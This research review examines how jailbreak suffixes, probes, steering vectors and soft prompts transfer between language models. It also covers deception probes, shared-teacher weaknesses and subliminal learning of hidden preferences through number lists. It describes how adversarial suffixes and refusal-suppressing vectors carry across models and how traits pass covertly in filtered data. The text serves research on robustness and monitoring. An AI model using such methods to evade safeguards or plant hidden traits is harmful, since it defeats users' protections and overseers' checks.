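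In the competition, human-written attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, about as rarely as the strings from Qwen3-4B. The strings' failure on Claude is therefore weak evidence that suffixes in particular are tied to a model family. The strings also rarely worked on Gemini, which is stronger evidence because Gemini models were not especially robust in other tests. 30% of the web-agent injections worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model was the easiest to break in the competition. The tests used different tasks, so the comparison is indirect.

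It is also unclear how much the strings contributed within the Qwen family. Each string surrounded a plain statement of what the attacker wanted, and on Qwen3-4B that statement alone worked about 25% of the time in one of the four test environments, about 20% in another and almost never in the other two. If the larger Qwen models also followed plain instructions, part of their 22–36% attack success rate would have occurred without the strings. Meade and colleagues, who counted only the increase that a suffix caused, found no such transfer between two sizes of Llama 2.

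The experiment also used only one source model, so it could not separate the effect of a target's relationship to that model from the effect of the target's robustness. A second source would help. If strings from Google's small Gemma model worked better on Gemini than on the large Qwen models, and strings from Qwen worked better on the large Qwen models than on Gemini, general robustness could not explain both results. Shared data, a shared tokenizer and distillation within each family would still be possible causes.

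### Predicting which suffixes transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, researchers at the Munich Center for Machine Learning, Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions looked inside the models to explain why adversarial suffixes transfer. They developed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of the study is therefore about transfer between requests within one model.

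The main predictors depend on the model's refusal direction $v$, the steering vector that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. If $h(p)$ is the activation vector for request $p$, and $h(p,s)$ the vector once suffix $s$ follows it, the suffix's push is

$$\text{push} = \langle h(p), v\rangle - \langle h(p,s), v\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote how far a vector extends along the refusal direction, so a large push means the suffix moved the activations far from refusal. The researchers also measured how far the request lay along $v$ without a suffix, and how much the suffix shifted the activations in directions unrelated to refusal.

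Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. In a regression with all three predictors, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 in Qwen 2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2. The request's own position mattered more in Vicuna, where requests further along the refusal direction were much harder to jailbreak. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in each model.

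The researchers tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For suffixes going from Llama to Qwen, all three predictors were statistically significant, and push and the request's position had effects of similar size. From Qwen to Llama, none of the predictors was significant, probably because so few suffixes worked. The suffixes from Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better, so the asymmetry appears here too. A suffix's push measures its strength, so these predictors can help correct for strength but can't detect a relationship between models. To detect one, researchers would have to test whether the same suffixes push unusually hard on both models of a related pair, compared with unrelated pairs.

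### Did it matter that Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT?

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, conjectured that their suffixes transferred so well to GPT models because the source model, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. They proposed training similar models on outputs from Claude and GPT-4, then checking whether attacks developed on those models work better on Claude and GPT-4. Researchers have since tested parts of the idea, but none of the experiments described here settles whether it explains the 2023 result.

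The original figures fit the conjecture only loosely. Suffixes developed on Vicuna alone succeeded on 34.3% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5, 34.5% with GPT-4, 2.6% with Claude 1 and none with Claude 2. They also succeeded on 31.7% with Google's PaLM 2, which was not Vicuna's teacher. However, Zou and colleagues tried each request eight times on PaLM 2 and counted a success if any try worked. If the tries were independent and all requests equally easy, 31.7% in eight tries would correspond to about 5% in one. Real tries are rarely independent, so the comparable figure is probably between 5% and 31.7%.

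Developing a suffix on Guanaco as well as Vicuna raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Guanaco is another open model and has no known link to Claude, so a source model can apparently help even if it never learned from the target. But that figure comes from a single suffix, and the search for suffixes depends a good deal on luck. When Meade's team repeated part of the work, suffixes again transferred to GPT-3.5 but hardly to GPT-4. The conjecture predicts this, because Vicuna learned from GPT-3.5's answers, but so does the simpler explanation that GPT-4 was more robust.

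Zou and colleagues tried Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs as sources. The resulting suffix had a higher average success rate across a set of closed models than suffixes from their other sources. The average doesn't show whether the improvement was concentrated on Claude, as the conjecture requires, or spread across every target, in which case the suffix was probably just stronger.

Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) came closer to the proposed test in *LoFT*. They trained Vicuna-based models further on each target's own answers, after which attack success rose by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. All three changes are in the predicted direction, but by far the largest was on ChatGPT, which Vicuna had already learned from. Claude may have been too robust for a better source model to make much difference, or a little extra training may not have been enough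 to make Vicuna resemble Claude.

The distillation experiments in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* support the general mechanism, since attacks developed on student models worked better on their teachers after the students trained on the teachers' harmless answers. To test whether the effect is specific to the teacher, researchers could train one copy of a base model on ChatGPT's answers and another on Claude's, then check whether attacks developed on each copy work relatively better on that copy's teacher.

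## Probes, steering vectors and soft prompts moved between models

Probes, steering vectors and soft prompts, unlike text jailbreaks, are lists of numbers that have meaning only inside the model they came from. Gupta and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that such a tool will rarely work on a second model, even if both models give the same output for every input.

### The same outputs from different activations

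In the proof, the first network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ activations, $\phi(x)$, and combines them using fixed weights $w$, so its output is $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second network has the same activations transformed by an invertible matrix $Q$, and its weights compensate for the change:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w, \qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

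The two networks' outputs always match, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding the same vector $\delta$ to each network's activations changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ happens to preserve the effect of $\delta$ on the output.

For example, if the first network has activations (3, 1) and weights (1, 0), its output is 3. If $Q$ swaps the two positions, the second network has activations (1, 3) and weights (0, 1), and its output is also 3. Adding 1 to the first activation raises the first network's output to 4 but leaves the second network's at 3.

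Gupta and colleagues then let $Q$ be a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) and choose the $\delta$ that has the largest effect on the first network for its length. The share of that effect that carries over is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 activations, that is about 1.2%. The probability that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion. The paper acknowledges that real models differ by more than a random rotation, so these figures are only illustrative.

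The team's experiments are consistent with the proof. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture, training data and training method, changing only the random seed. Alterations to the pictures that were developed on some classifiers worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Alterations to the activations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. So when a tool that acts on activations fails to transfer between two models, that isn't evidence that they had different data or training methods.

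For language models, Gupta's team used soft prompts of 80 vectors each. They tested eight models in three groups. Models in the same group had the same number of activations per layer, so the vectors would fit. Soft prompts optimised to jailbreak one model had almost no effect on the others. Some also had little effect on their own source model, which limits what can be concluded from the failures. But soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama, saved at different stages of fine-tuning on three datasets. Many worked as well on the other versions as on the source.

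The Llama versions had nearly the same activations, position by position. For any two of them, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA was much less useful for distinguishing the two groups, because it was above 0.99 for the Llama versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA ignores rotations, and with only 100 prompts and 4,096 activations, even noise would score about 0.98.

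The same idea may explain a puzzling result in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that pictures optimised to jailbreak one model generally failed on others. They saw partial transfer only between models with identical pretraining and starting weights, or between checkpoints of one model. Gupta and colleagues point out that each model uses a learned converter to turn pictures into activations for the language model, and that these converters work differently. Text suffixes optimised on two of 16 such models did transfer, with success rates from 0% to 100% on the other 14. The conference version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), reports that aligning two models' representations restores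 transfer for image jailbreaks.

When a text jailbreak works on two models, they behave alike in that respect, but their activations may not match at all. This is consistent with Angell's finding that models with similar representations share more jailbreaks, because his team measured neighbour overlap, which doesn't change when a model's activations are rotated.

### Tools that work with no translation

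A probe or soft prompt that works unchanged on another company's model is much stronger evidence of a connection between the models than a shared jailbreak, because such transfer would be very unlikely between models with separate starting weights but is common between a model and its fine-tuned descendants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on the base version of Mistral-7B, then applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned version. On six datasets, they were at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than probes trained on the instruction-tuned version, and on two they were more than 4 points more accurate.

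Text-embedding models are a similar example. They turn a whole text into one vector, mainly so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, compared vectors from several of these models in batches of 8,192 texts. Between any two of the models GTE, Stella and E5, a vector's closest match in the other model's batch came from the same text 99–100% of the time, without converting the vectors first. For all other pairs of models, the figure was about 0%.

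All three models are built on BERT, an early language model from Google, and the most likely explanation for the match is that their developers started from the same pretrained weights. A similar architecture isn't enough for a match, because a fourth model, Granite, matched none of them even though it is based on RoBERTa, which has a design close to BERT's but separately trained weights.

Distillation alone would not normally produce this kind of match. A student that starts from its own random weights can learn to give its teacher's answers while arranging its activations differently, like the second network in the proof. The test can't rule out that a developer copied weights, because someone could reorder a copied model's activations without changing its answers, as $Q$ swapped the two positions in the example.

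Probes that read outputs instead of activations can be moved between models without matching up the models' activation coordinates, because a probability for a given word means the same thing in every model. *The Model's Tell* (2026) uses the probabilities a chatbot gives to a fixed piece of text to detect attempts to extract its hidden instructions. Its probes often worked on other models without retraining, both within families and between them. As with text jailbreaks, this transfer is evidence only that the models behave similarly.

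### Fitting a map first

When two models don't share coordinates, researchers usually move a tool between them by running both on the same texts and fitting a map that approximates the target model's activations from the source model's. In model stitching, the early layers of one model process a text, the map converts their activations, and the later layers of the other model finish the prediction.

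Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together pairs of models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They connected the earlier layers of one model to the later layers of another with a map that was linear apart from an added constant. Loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, was 8–39% higher in the stitched models than in the models that supplied their later layers.

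The worst stitch, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion one, raised loss from the larger model's own 2.36 to 3.28. The correct token typically got about 40% of the probability that the larger model alone would have given it. The stitch from the smaller GPT-2 model to the larger one lost much less. Its loss of 3.08 almost matched the smaller model's own 3.07, so the map preserved nearly everything the smaller model had computed.

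Probes also transferred well between the two Pythia models. After translation, a probe trained on the smaller model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained there directly. Results for steering were mixed. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 reply in a particular language. Depending on the language, these tended to work either about as well as the target model's own vectors or hardly at all. A map between models can therefore be accurate on average but still mistranslate the direction that a particular probe or steering vector uses.

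Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models without using any texts. A language model stores a vector for each token, which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. The team fitted the map by matching these vectors for 100,000 tokens, then used it to move steering vectors from one model to the other. This worked for several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one, and it also worked among GPT-2 models.

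The map was built without information about the behaviours being steered, which makes the result more convincing, but the method needs two models with the same tokens. Both tests stayed within one model family, where Lee and colleagues assume that the training data overlap heavily. Being in the same family doesn't guarantee a good map, since token vectors in the Gemma 2 models were much less alike.

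Maps can also connect models from different families. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using about a thousand conversations. Their method learns which layers of the two models correspond and usually builds each target layer from several source layers.

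On new prompts, the translated activations were closest to the target model's activations for the same prompt 81–85% of the time. Maps to or from Gemma were the least accurate. Maps between Llama and Qwen models also cross families, so crossing families can't be the whole reason. The translated activations were less useful for running a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions. Its average AUROC was only 0.66–0.69, where 0.5 is chance. On all three test sets, steering vectors that suppress refusals worked more often on average with these maps than with simpler ones. Those averages combine pairs within and between families, so they don't show how much being in the same family helps.

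In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first posted in August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit found an even larger gap between translating activations and using them. He fitted maps between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which come from three developers. Given one model's activations for a new question, the maps picked out the other model's activations for that question from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5–15% for untrained maps and 5% by chance.

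He then inserted the translated activations into the target model while it answered an otherwise empty prompt. A trial counted as a success if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the other 19, measured using the target model's own activations. From Qwen to Phi-3, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when he inserted activations for a different question. No trials succeeded for either pair with Mistral as the target. Even successful outputs matched the original question only loosely. For example, activations for a question about a bicycle's wheels led Phi-3 to write about how many legs animals have.

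Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that success depends on architecture. A map to a fourth model, FLAN-T5, supports this because FLAN-T5 has a different design and the map performed at chance. But Qwen, Phi-3 and Mistral share the same general design, so that can't explain why injection worked on Phi-3 and not on Mistral. Differences in size or instruction tuning might explain it. The positive result is also fragile, because the 30 trials were ten questions repeated three times each, and as few as three questions could account for all seven successes.

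### When the map supplies the match

A linear map between two models with 4,096 activations each has almost 17 million adjustable parameters. With that many, fitting the map can create a match that researchers then mistake for a discovery about the models.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report the closest match between transferred steering vectors and the target model's own. They moved vectors for 11 concepts between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Without steering, Llama 2 gave a 64% probability to answers that showed corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Its own steering vector raised this to 91.2%, and vectors from the other two models raised it to 91.4%. On some concepts, the target's own vector had little effect. Llama 2's sycophancy vector raised the relevant probability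 only from 69.2% to 70.1%, so a transferred vector with no effect would have come within one percentage point of that result.

For these tests, the team fitted each map on the same texts from which they had calculated the steering vector, and this can guarantee success. Let $A_S$ and $A_T$ be tables of the source and target models' activations, with one row per text. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is an average difference between rows, so we can write it as $cA_S$, where $c$ holds a positive or negative weight for each text. If there are fewer texts than activations per text, a least-squares map $M$ can normally fit every text exactly, which means that $A_SM = A_T$. The transferred vector is then

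$$(cA_S)M = c(A_SM) = cA_T,$$

which is the target model's own steering vector.

Suppose the source model's activations are (1, 0, 0) for a happy text and (0, 1, 0) for a sad one, and the target's are (5, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 3). The source's steering vector is the difference between its activations, (1, −1, 0). A linear map that sends each text's source activations to its target activations turns this vector into (2, −1, −2), the difference between the target's activations. Random source activations would give the same result. With around 4,000 activations per text, this would happen for any concept with fewer than about 2,000 pairs of contrasting texts.

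Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on texts about one concept and used them to move the vector for another. They concluded that different concepts share a single map. This is a much better test, because the texts used to fit the map don't directly provide the target model's vector for the second concept. The test is still not completely independent, since the texts for seven of the concepts have the same two-option question format.

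*PRISM* (2026) studies models that call software tools. It fits a map between a small model and its larger sibling using only harmless inputs, then uses the map to transfer directions for changing the models' behaviour. This deliberately keeps the fitting data separate from the behaviour, which is good practice, but results from two siblings can't show whether unrelated models would match.

Another safeguard is to restrict the map. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a map that can only rotate or reflect activations, which leaves distances and angles unchanged, so it can fit many texts closely only if both models already arrange them in similar ways. On the paper's measure of steering, the transferred vectors scored an average of 5.6 points lower than the target model's own vectors. An unrestricted linear map performed worse and less consistently. But even a rotation can turn any single vector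 to point in the direction of any other, so researchers still need to test the map on concepts left out of the fitting.

Results also depend on what researchers fit the map to. If they train it to make the stitched model's final outputs correct, it may give the later layers an odd input that happens to produce the right answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls such tests potentially "overly forgiving". Fitting the map to the target model's activations has the opposite problem, because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore.

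*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map itself has learned. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, and a flexible map may be able to use it. If the result is nearly as good as with a trained source, little of the success comes from what the source model learned. The main controls are these:

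| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Steer with random directions of the same length | Any push of that size would change the behaviour |
| Refit the map with an untrained source model | The map does the work, whatever the source has learned |
| Test on concepts left out of the fitting | The map has stored the target's own vectors |
| Insert translated activations from an unrelated input | Any translated activations would have the same effect |

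Few studies use all four controls. *Atlas-Alignment* compared its results with random steering, and Cárdenas Piepereit used activations from an unrelated question. He also tested an untrained map, which shows that fitting the map helped but not that the source model had to be trained. He compared trained and untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 directly, and the result depended on the measure. Training lowered CKA from about 0.8 to below 0.02 but raised neighbour overlap from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30.

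### Probes for truth and deception

Some probes can move between models without a fitted map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred texts as anchors and describe every other text by how its activations relate to those of the anchors. If $h(x)$ is the list of a model's activations for text $x$ across all its layers, and $a_1,\ldots,a_k$ are the anchors, the description is

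$$r(x) = \big(\angle(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \angle(h(x),h(a_k))\big),$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two lists of activations. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change any of these angles, so the two networks in Gupta's proof would have identical descriptions whenever $Q$ is a rotation. A probe trained on one model's angles can read another's directly, even if the models differ in size. Since no one fits anything to the target, a successful transfer can't be the map's doing.

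Bakker and Louizos first confirmed that ordinary probes fail when moved between models. Probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations. Probes trained on angles did much better. The table gives their average AUROC on target models. For each target, it uses the source probe that had worked best on other models.

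| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| The correct option on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out to be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

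Probes sometimes failed to transfer even though the target model contained the information. On TruthfulQA, probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, though a probe trained on that model worked well. On maths, probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored about 0.52, while probes trained on it scored almost 0.79. Differences in size were less of an obstacle. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

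These results are good evidence that the models share some structure, but that structure may not be a representation of truth. Probes for the option a model was about to choose transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.983. If a model usually answers correctly, a probe can find the correct option by detecting which one the model will choose. This would explain why transfer was weaker for less accurate targets, such as Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA.

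The maths result has a similar alternative explanation. Some problems are hard for most models, so a probe that detects a problem's difficulty will predict success on models that have little else in common. A simple check could predict the target model's success from the source model's activations, or from the text of the problem alone. If either works as well as the transferred probe, the result shows only that both models encode what the problem is about.

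*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used the same kind of description to look for deception. A probe trained on one model family to separate lies from honest answers had an average AUROC of 0.933 on two other families. Nyoma had elicited the lies with a role-play instruction and the honest answers with short, direct questions, so the probe might have learned to detect role-play. When the method of eliciting lies also changed, the average fell to 0.821. The prompt format probably explains some, but not all, of the original result.

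The study used small models and short lists of facts, and its steering tests did not support the probe results. In eight attempts, adding the deception direction to a model that was answering honestly produced incoherent text but no coherent lies. In another eight, subtracting it from a lying model never made the model answer truthfully. The probe may therefore detect something that accompanies lying but doesn't cause it. Even a probe that worked on every model would not show that the models lie by the same internal process.

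### Translation without matching texts

Most of these methods require knowing which activations in the two models come from the same text. When Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which, they still matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly from the distances between them, compared with 0.16% by chance. In principle, the arrangement of a model's vectors might be enough to align it with another model.

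Jha and colleagues translated vectors between text-embedding models without using pairs of vectors from the same text, to test a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts, and trains a translator in both directions at once. It also trains a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator improves by producing vectors that the second network classifies as real. The training also rewards the translator for recovering the original vector after a round trip and for preserving how similar vectors are to one another.

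The team tested the translations on new texts from the same source, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Between models with different backbones (the language models they are built on), the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 82–100% of the time. Without translation, these pairs scored about 0%, so the method must have found a correspondence that the choice of coordinates had hidden. Because the method had no matched texts to memorise, this result is better evidence of shared structure than success with a map fitted on pairs.

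The translators were less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the translator from Granite to GTR, a model built on Google's T5, found the correct vector 60% of the time, while the one from GTR to E5 found it only 1% of the time. Chance is about 0.01%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result.

It is still unclear why the models share this structure. Developers train all embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, and can draw on much of the same public text. The experiment therefore can't distinguish convergence from the effects of shared data or a shared training recipe. Shared lineage is an unlikely explanation for most of the pairs, because translation worked between models built on BERT, RoBERTa and T5, which Google and Meta pretrained separately.

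Successful transfer after translation is thus weak evidence that one model descends from another. The amount of translation a pair needs could be more informative. Fine-tuned versions of one model need none, whereas Sudakov's team fitted each map on about a thousand conversations and the probes they moved still had only modest accuracy on average. Researchers could fit the same restricted map to many pairs whose history is known, using 10, 100 and then 1,000 texts, and record how well held-out probes work at each stage. If related pairs needed far fewer texts than unrelated pairs of similar size and ability, investigators could use these results as a baseline for judging a pair whose history is disputed.

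## What students inherit from a shared teacher

Researchers who train the student models themselves know which model learned from which. Two lines of experiment in 2026 used this knowledge. One measured whether students of the same teacher come to share weaknesses, and the other tested whether a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences.

### Counting the attacks that break a pool

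Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a set share of a pool, divided by the number of models in it. If the pool has $M$ models, $C(a)$ is the set of models that attack $a$ breaks, and $s$ is the required share, then

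$$\text{SAR}_s = \frac{1}{M}\min\Big\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{a\in V} C(a)\Big| \ge sM\Big\},$$

where $V$ is a set of attacks and $|V|$ is how many it contains.

Suppose a pool has four models, A to D. One attack breaks A, B and C, and another breaks C and D. Breaking the whole pool takes two attacks, so its SAR is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking three-quarters of the pool takes one attack, so the SAR for that share is 1/4, or 0.25. In a second pool of four models, each attack breaks only one model, so the figures are 1 and 0.75. An attacker can break every model in both pools, so testing each model on its own would make the pools look equally weak.

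Nobody can try every possible attack, so the team searches for one that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. This procedure can overestimate the SAR but never underestimate it. With eight models to break, it may use up to $1+\ln 8$, or about 3.1, times the minimum number of attacks even if every search finds the best attack available. A lower estimate can therefore mean that the models share more weaknesses, or only that attacks on them have become easier to find.

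The team began with three pools of 20 small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks in the least varied pool differed only in their starting weights, while those in the most varied pool also differed in training data, training method and architecture. When attacks could alter the pictures only slightly, the most varied pool was much harder to break with a few attacks. The team then trained the 20 varied networks on 240,000 new pictures labelled by one teacher network. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, although attacks tailored to individual networks succeeded about as often as before.

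Shared training data, rather than the teacher, may have caused this. The 20 networks had previously differed partly in their training data, but now they all learned from the same 240,000 pictures. The teacher classified 99.5% of its test pictures correctly, so most of the labels it supplied were probably correct, and labels written by people might have had much the same effect.

The two main pools of language models were a medium pool of five Qwen models and one Llama model, and a large pool of eight models from five developers. Each pool was compared at three stages: in its original form, after fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and after further fine-tuning on reasoning attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the number of adversarial suffixes needed to break every model in the pool, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

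| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (8 models) | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Medium (6 models) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's reasoning lowered the count by a quarter in the large pool but by only 6% in the medium one. Fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning then lowered it by 44% in the medium pool and 6% in the large one. Because Claude's reasoning always came second, its effect can't be separated from the effect of a second round of fine-tuning.

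### The teacher or the fine-tuning?

These experiments compare a pool of models before and after training on a shared teacher. They lack a control pool in which each model learned from a different teacher, so part or all of the fall could come from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, as Angell's team found when distilling on harmless prompts.

Weaker refusals lower the count even if the models have nothing new in common. If more attacks work on each model, any one attack is likely to break more of the pool. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also count a model as broken if it complies with the plain request, with no attack applied. The six models in the medium pool started as raw text predictors with no safety training, so fine-tuning on worked reasoning may have made them better at answering any request, including harmful ones.

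The team's best evidence against this explanation comes from a third pool, which contains ten small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness (the share of tailored attacks that a model resists) fell by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. If fine-tuning had merely weakened every model, one might expect the two measures to fall together.

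SAR can fall while individual robustness stays the same, because individual robustness measures only whether a tailored attack succeeds. Once one does, the model's score stays the same even if ten more attacks start to work. Suppose that models A and B fall only to attack 1, and C and D only to attack 2. If fine-tuning weakens C and D enough for attack 1 to break them too, SAR halves from 0.5 to 0.25 while individual robustness stays at zero. A comparison pool in which each model learns from a different teacher's answers to the same prompts would show whether the shared teacher caused the drop. If SAR fell just as far in that pool, the shared teacher would not be the cause.

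### Preferences carried by numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher by training on the teacher's outputs, even though they don't appear to contain the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and many teams have since repeated and varied their experiment.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a typical version of the experiment. The teacher is an ordinary chat model instructed to love an animal such as the panda. It continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists and then answers questions about its favourite animal. A control student trains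 on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students often adopted their teacher's favourite animal. The effect was larger for politicians. Control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, but students of a teacher instructed to favour him did so in about 78%. A simple classifier trained to tell the panda teacher's lists from the control lists did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53.

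In other cases the effect was weaker or reversed. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that preferred those animals. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B.

A model's apparent immunity may depend on how researchers trained and tested it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got students of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to name the target animal nearly every time. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction to it:

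$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction $BA$ can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that in Qwen, a preference for cats passed from teacher to student best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles passed best at rank 64. Neither passed when they trained all the weights.

The system prompt used in testing (the standing instructions a chat model gets before the user's message) mattered just as much. Qwen students trained with a system prompt that called them ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt. With Qwen's default system prompt, they did so in 0.9%, so someone who tested only with the default would have concluded that the trait wasn't there.

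### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

The simplest explanation applies when the teacher acquired its preference through fine-tuning. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small and includes whatever makes it love owls. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts change as its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

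$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, even though the prompts have nothing to do with owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different matrix, $J_S$, and the overlap becomes $\eta\,\Delta \cdot J_S^{\top}J\Delta$, which can just as easily be negative.

In most experiments, however, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, so there is no $\Delta$ to move towards. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts like a steering vector. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the instruction and with a neutral one. Training the student on the teacher's lists shifted the student's activations in a similar direction.

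They then tested whether these directions cause the effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, the lists transmitted the preference again. Undoing the shift along the learned direction in trained students removed more than half of the trait.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the vector that makes one model express a preference for owls also makes it write 412 slightly more often, through an accident of its weights. A filter that removes every mention of birds would leave the extra 412s in place. A student with the same weights can imitate them by shifting its activations along the same vector, and it then starts to express a preference for owls too. In another company's model, the direction that produces more 412s may have no effect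 on preferences about animals.

Two further results fit this account. Of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, the four whose vectors did not change the model's answers also did not pass to students. Blank and colleagues also tested whether steering a model towards a trait helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait. Steering helped most reliably when the text came from the same model. Steering OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

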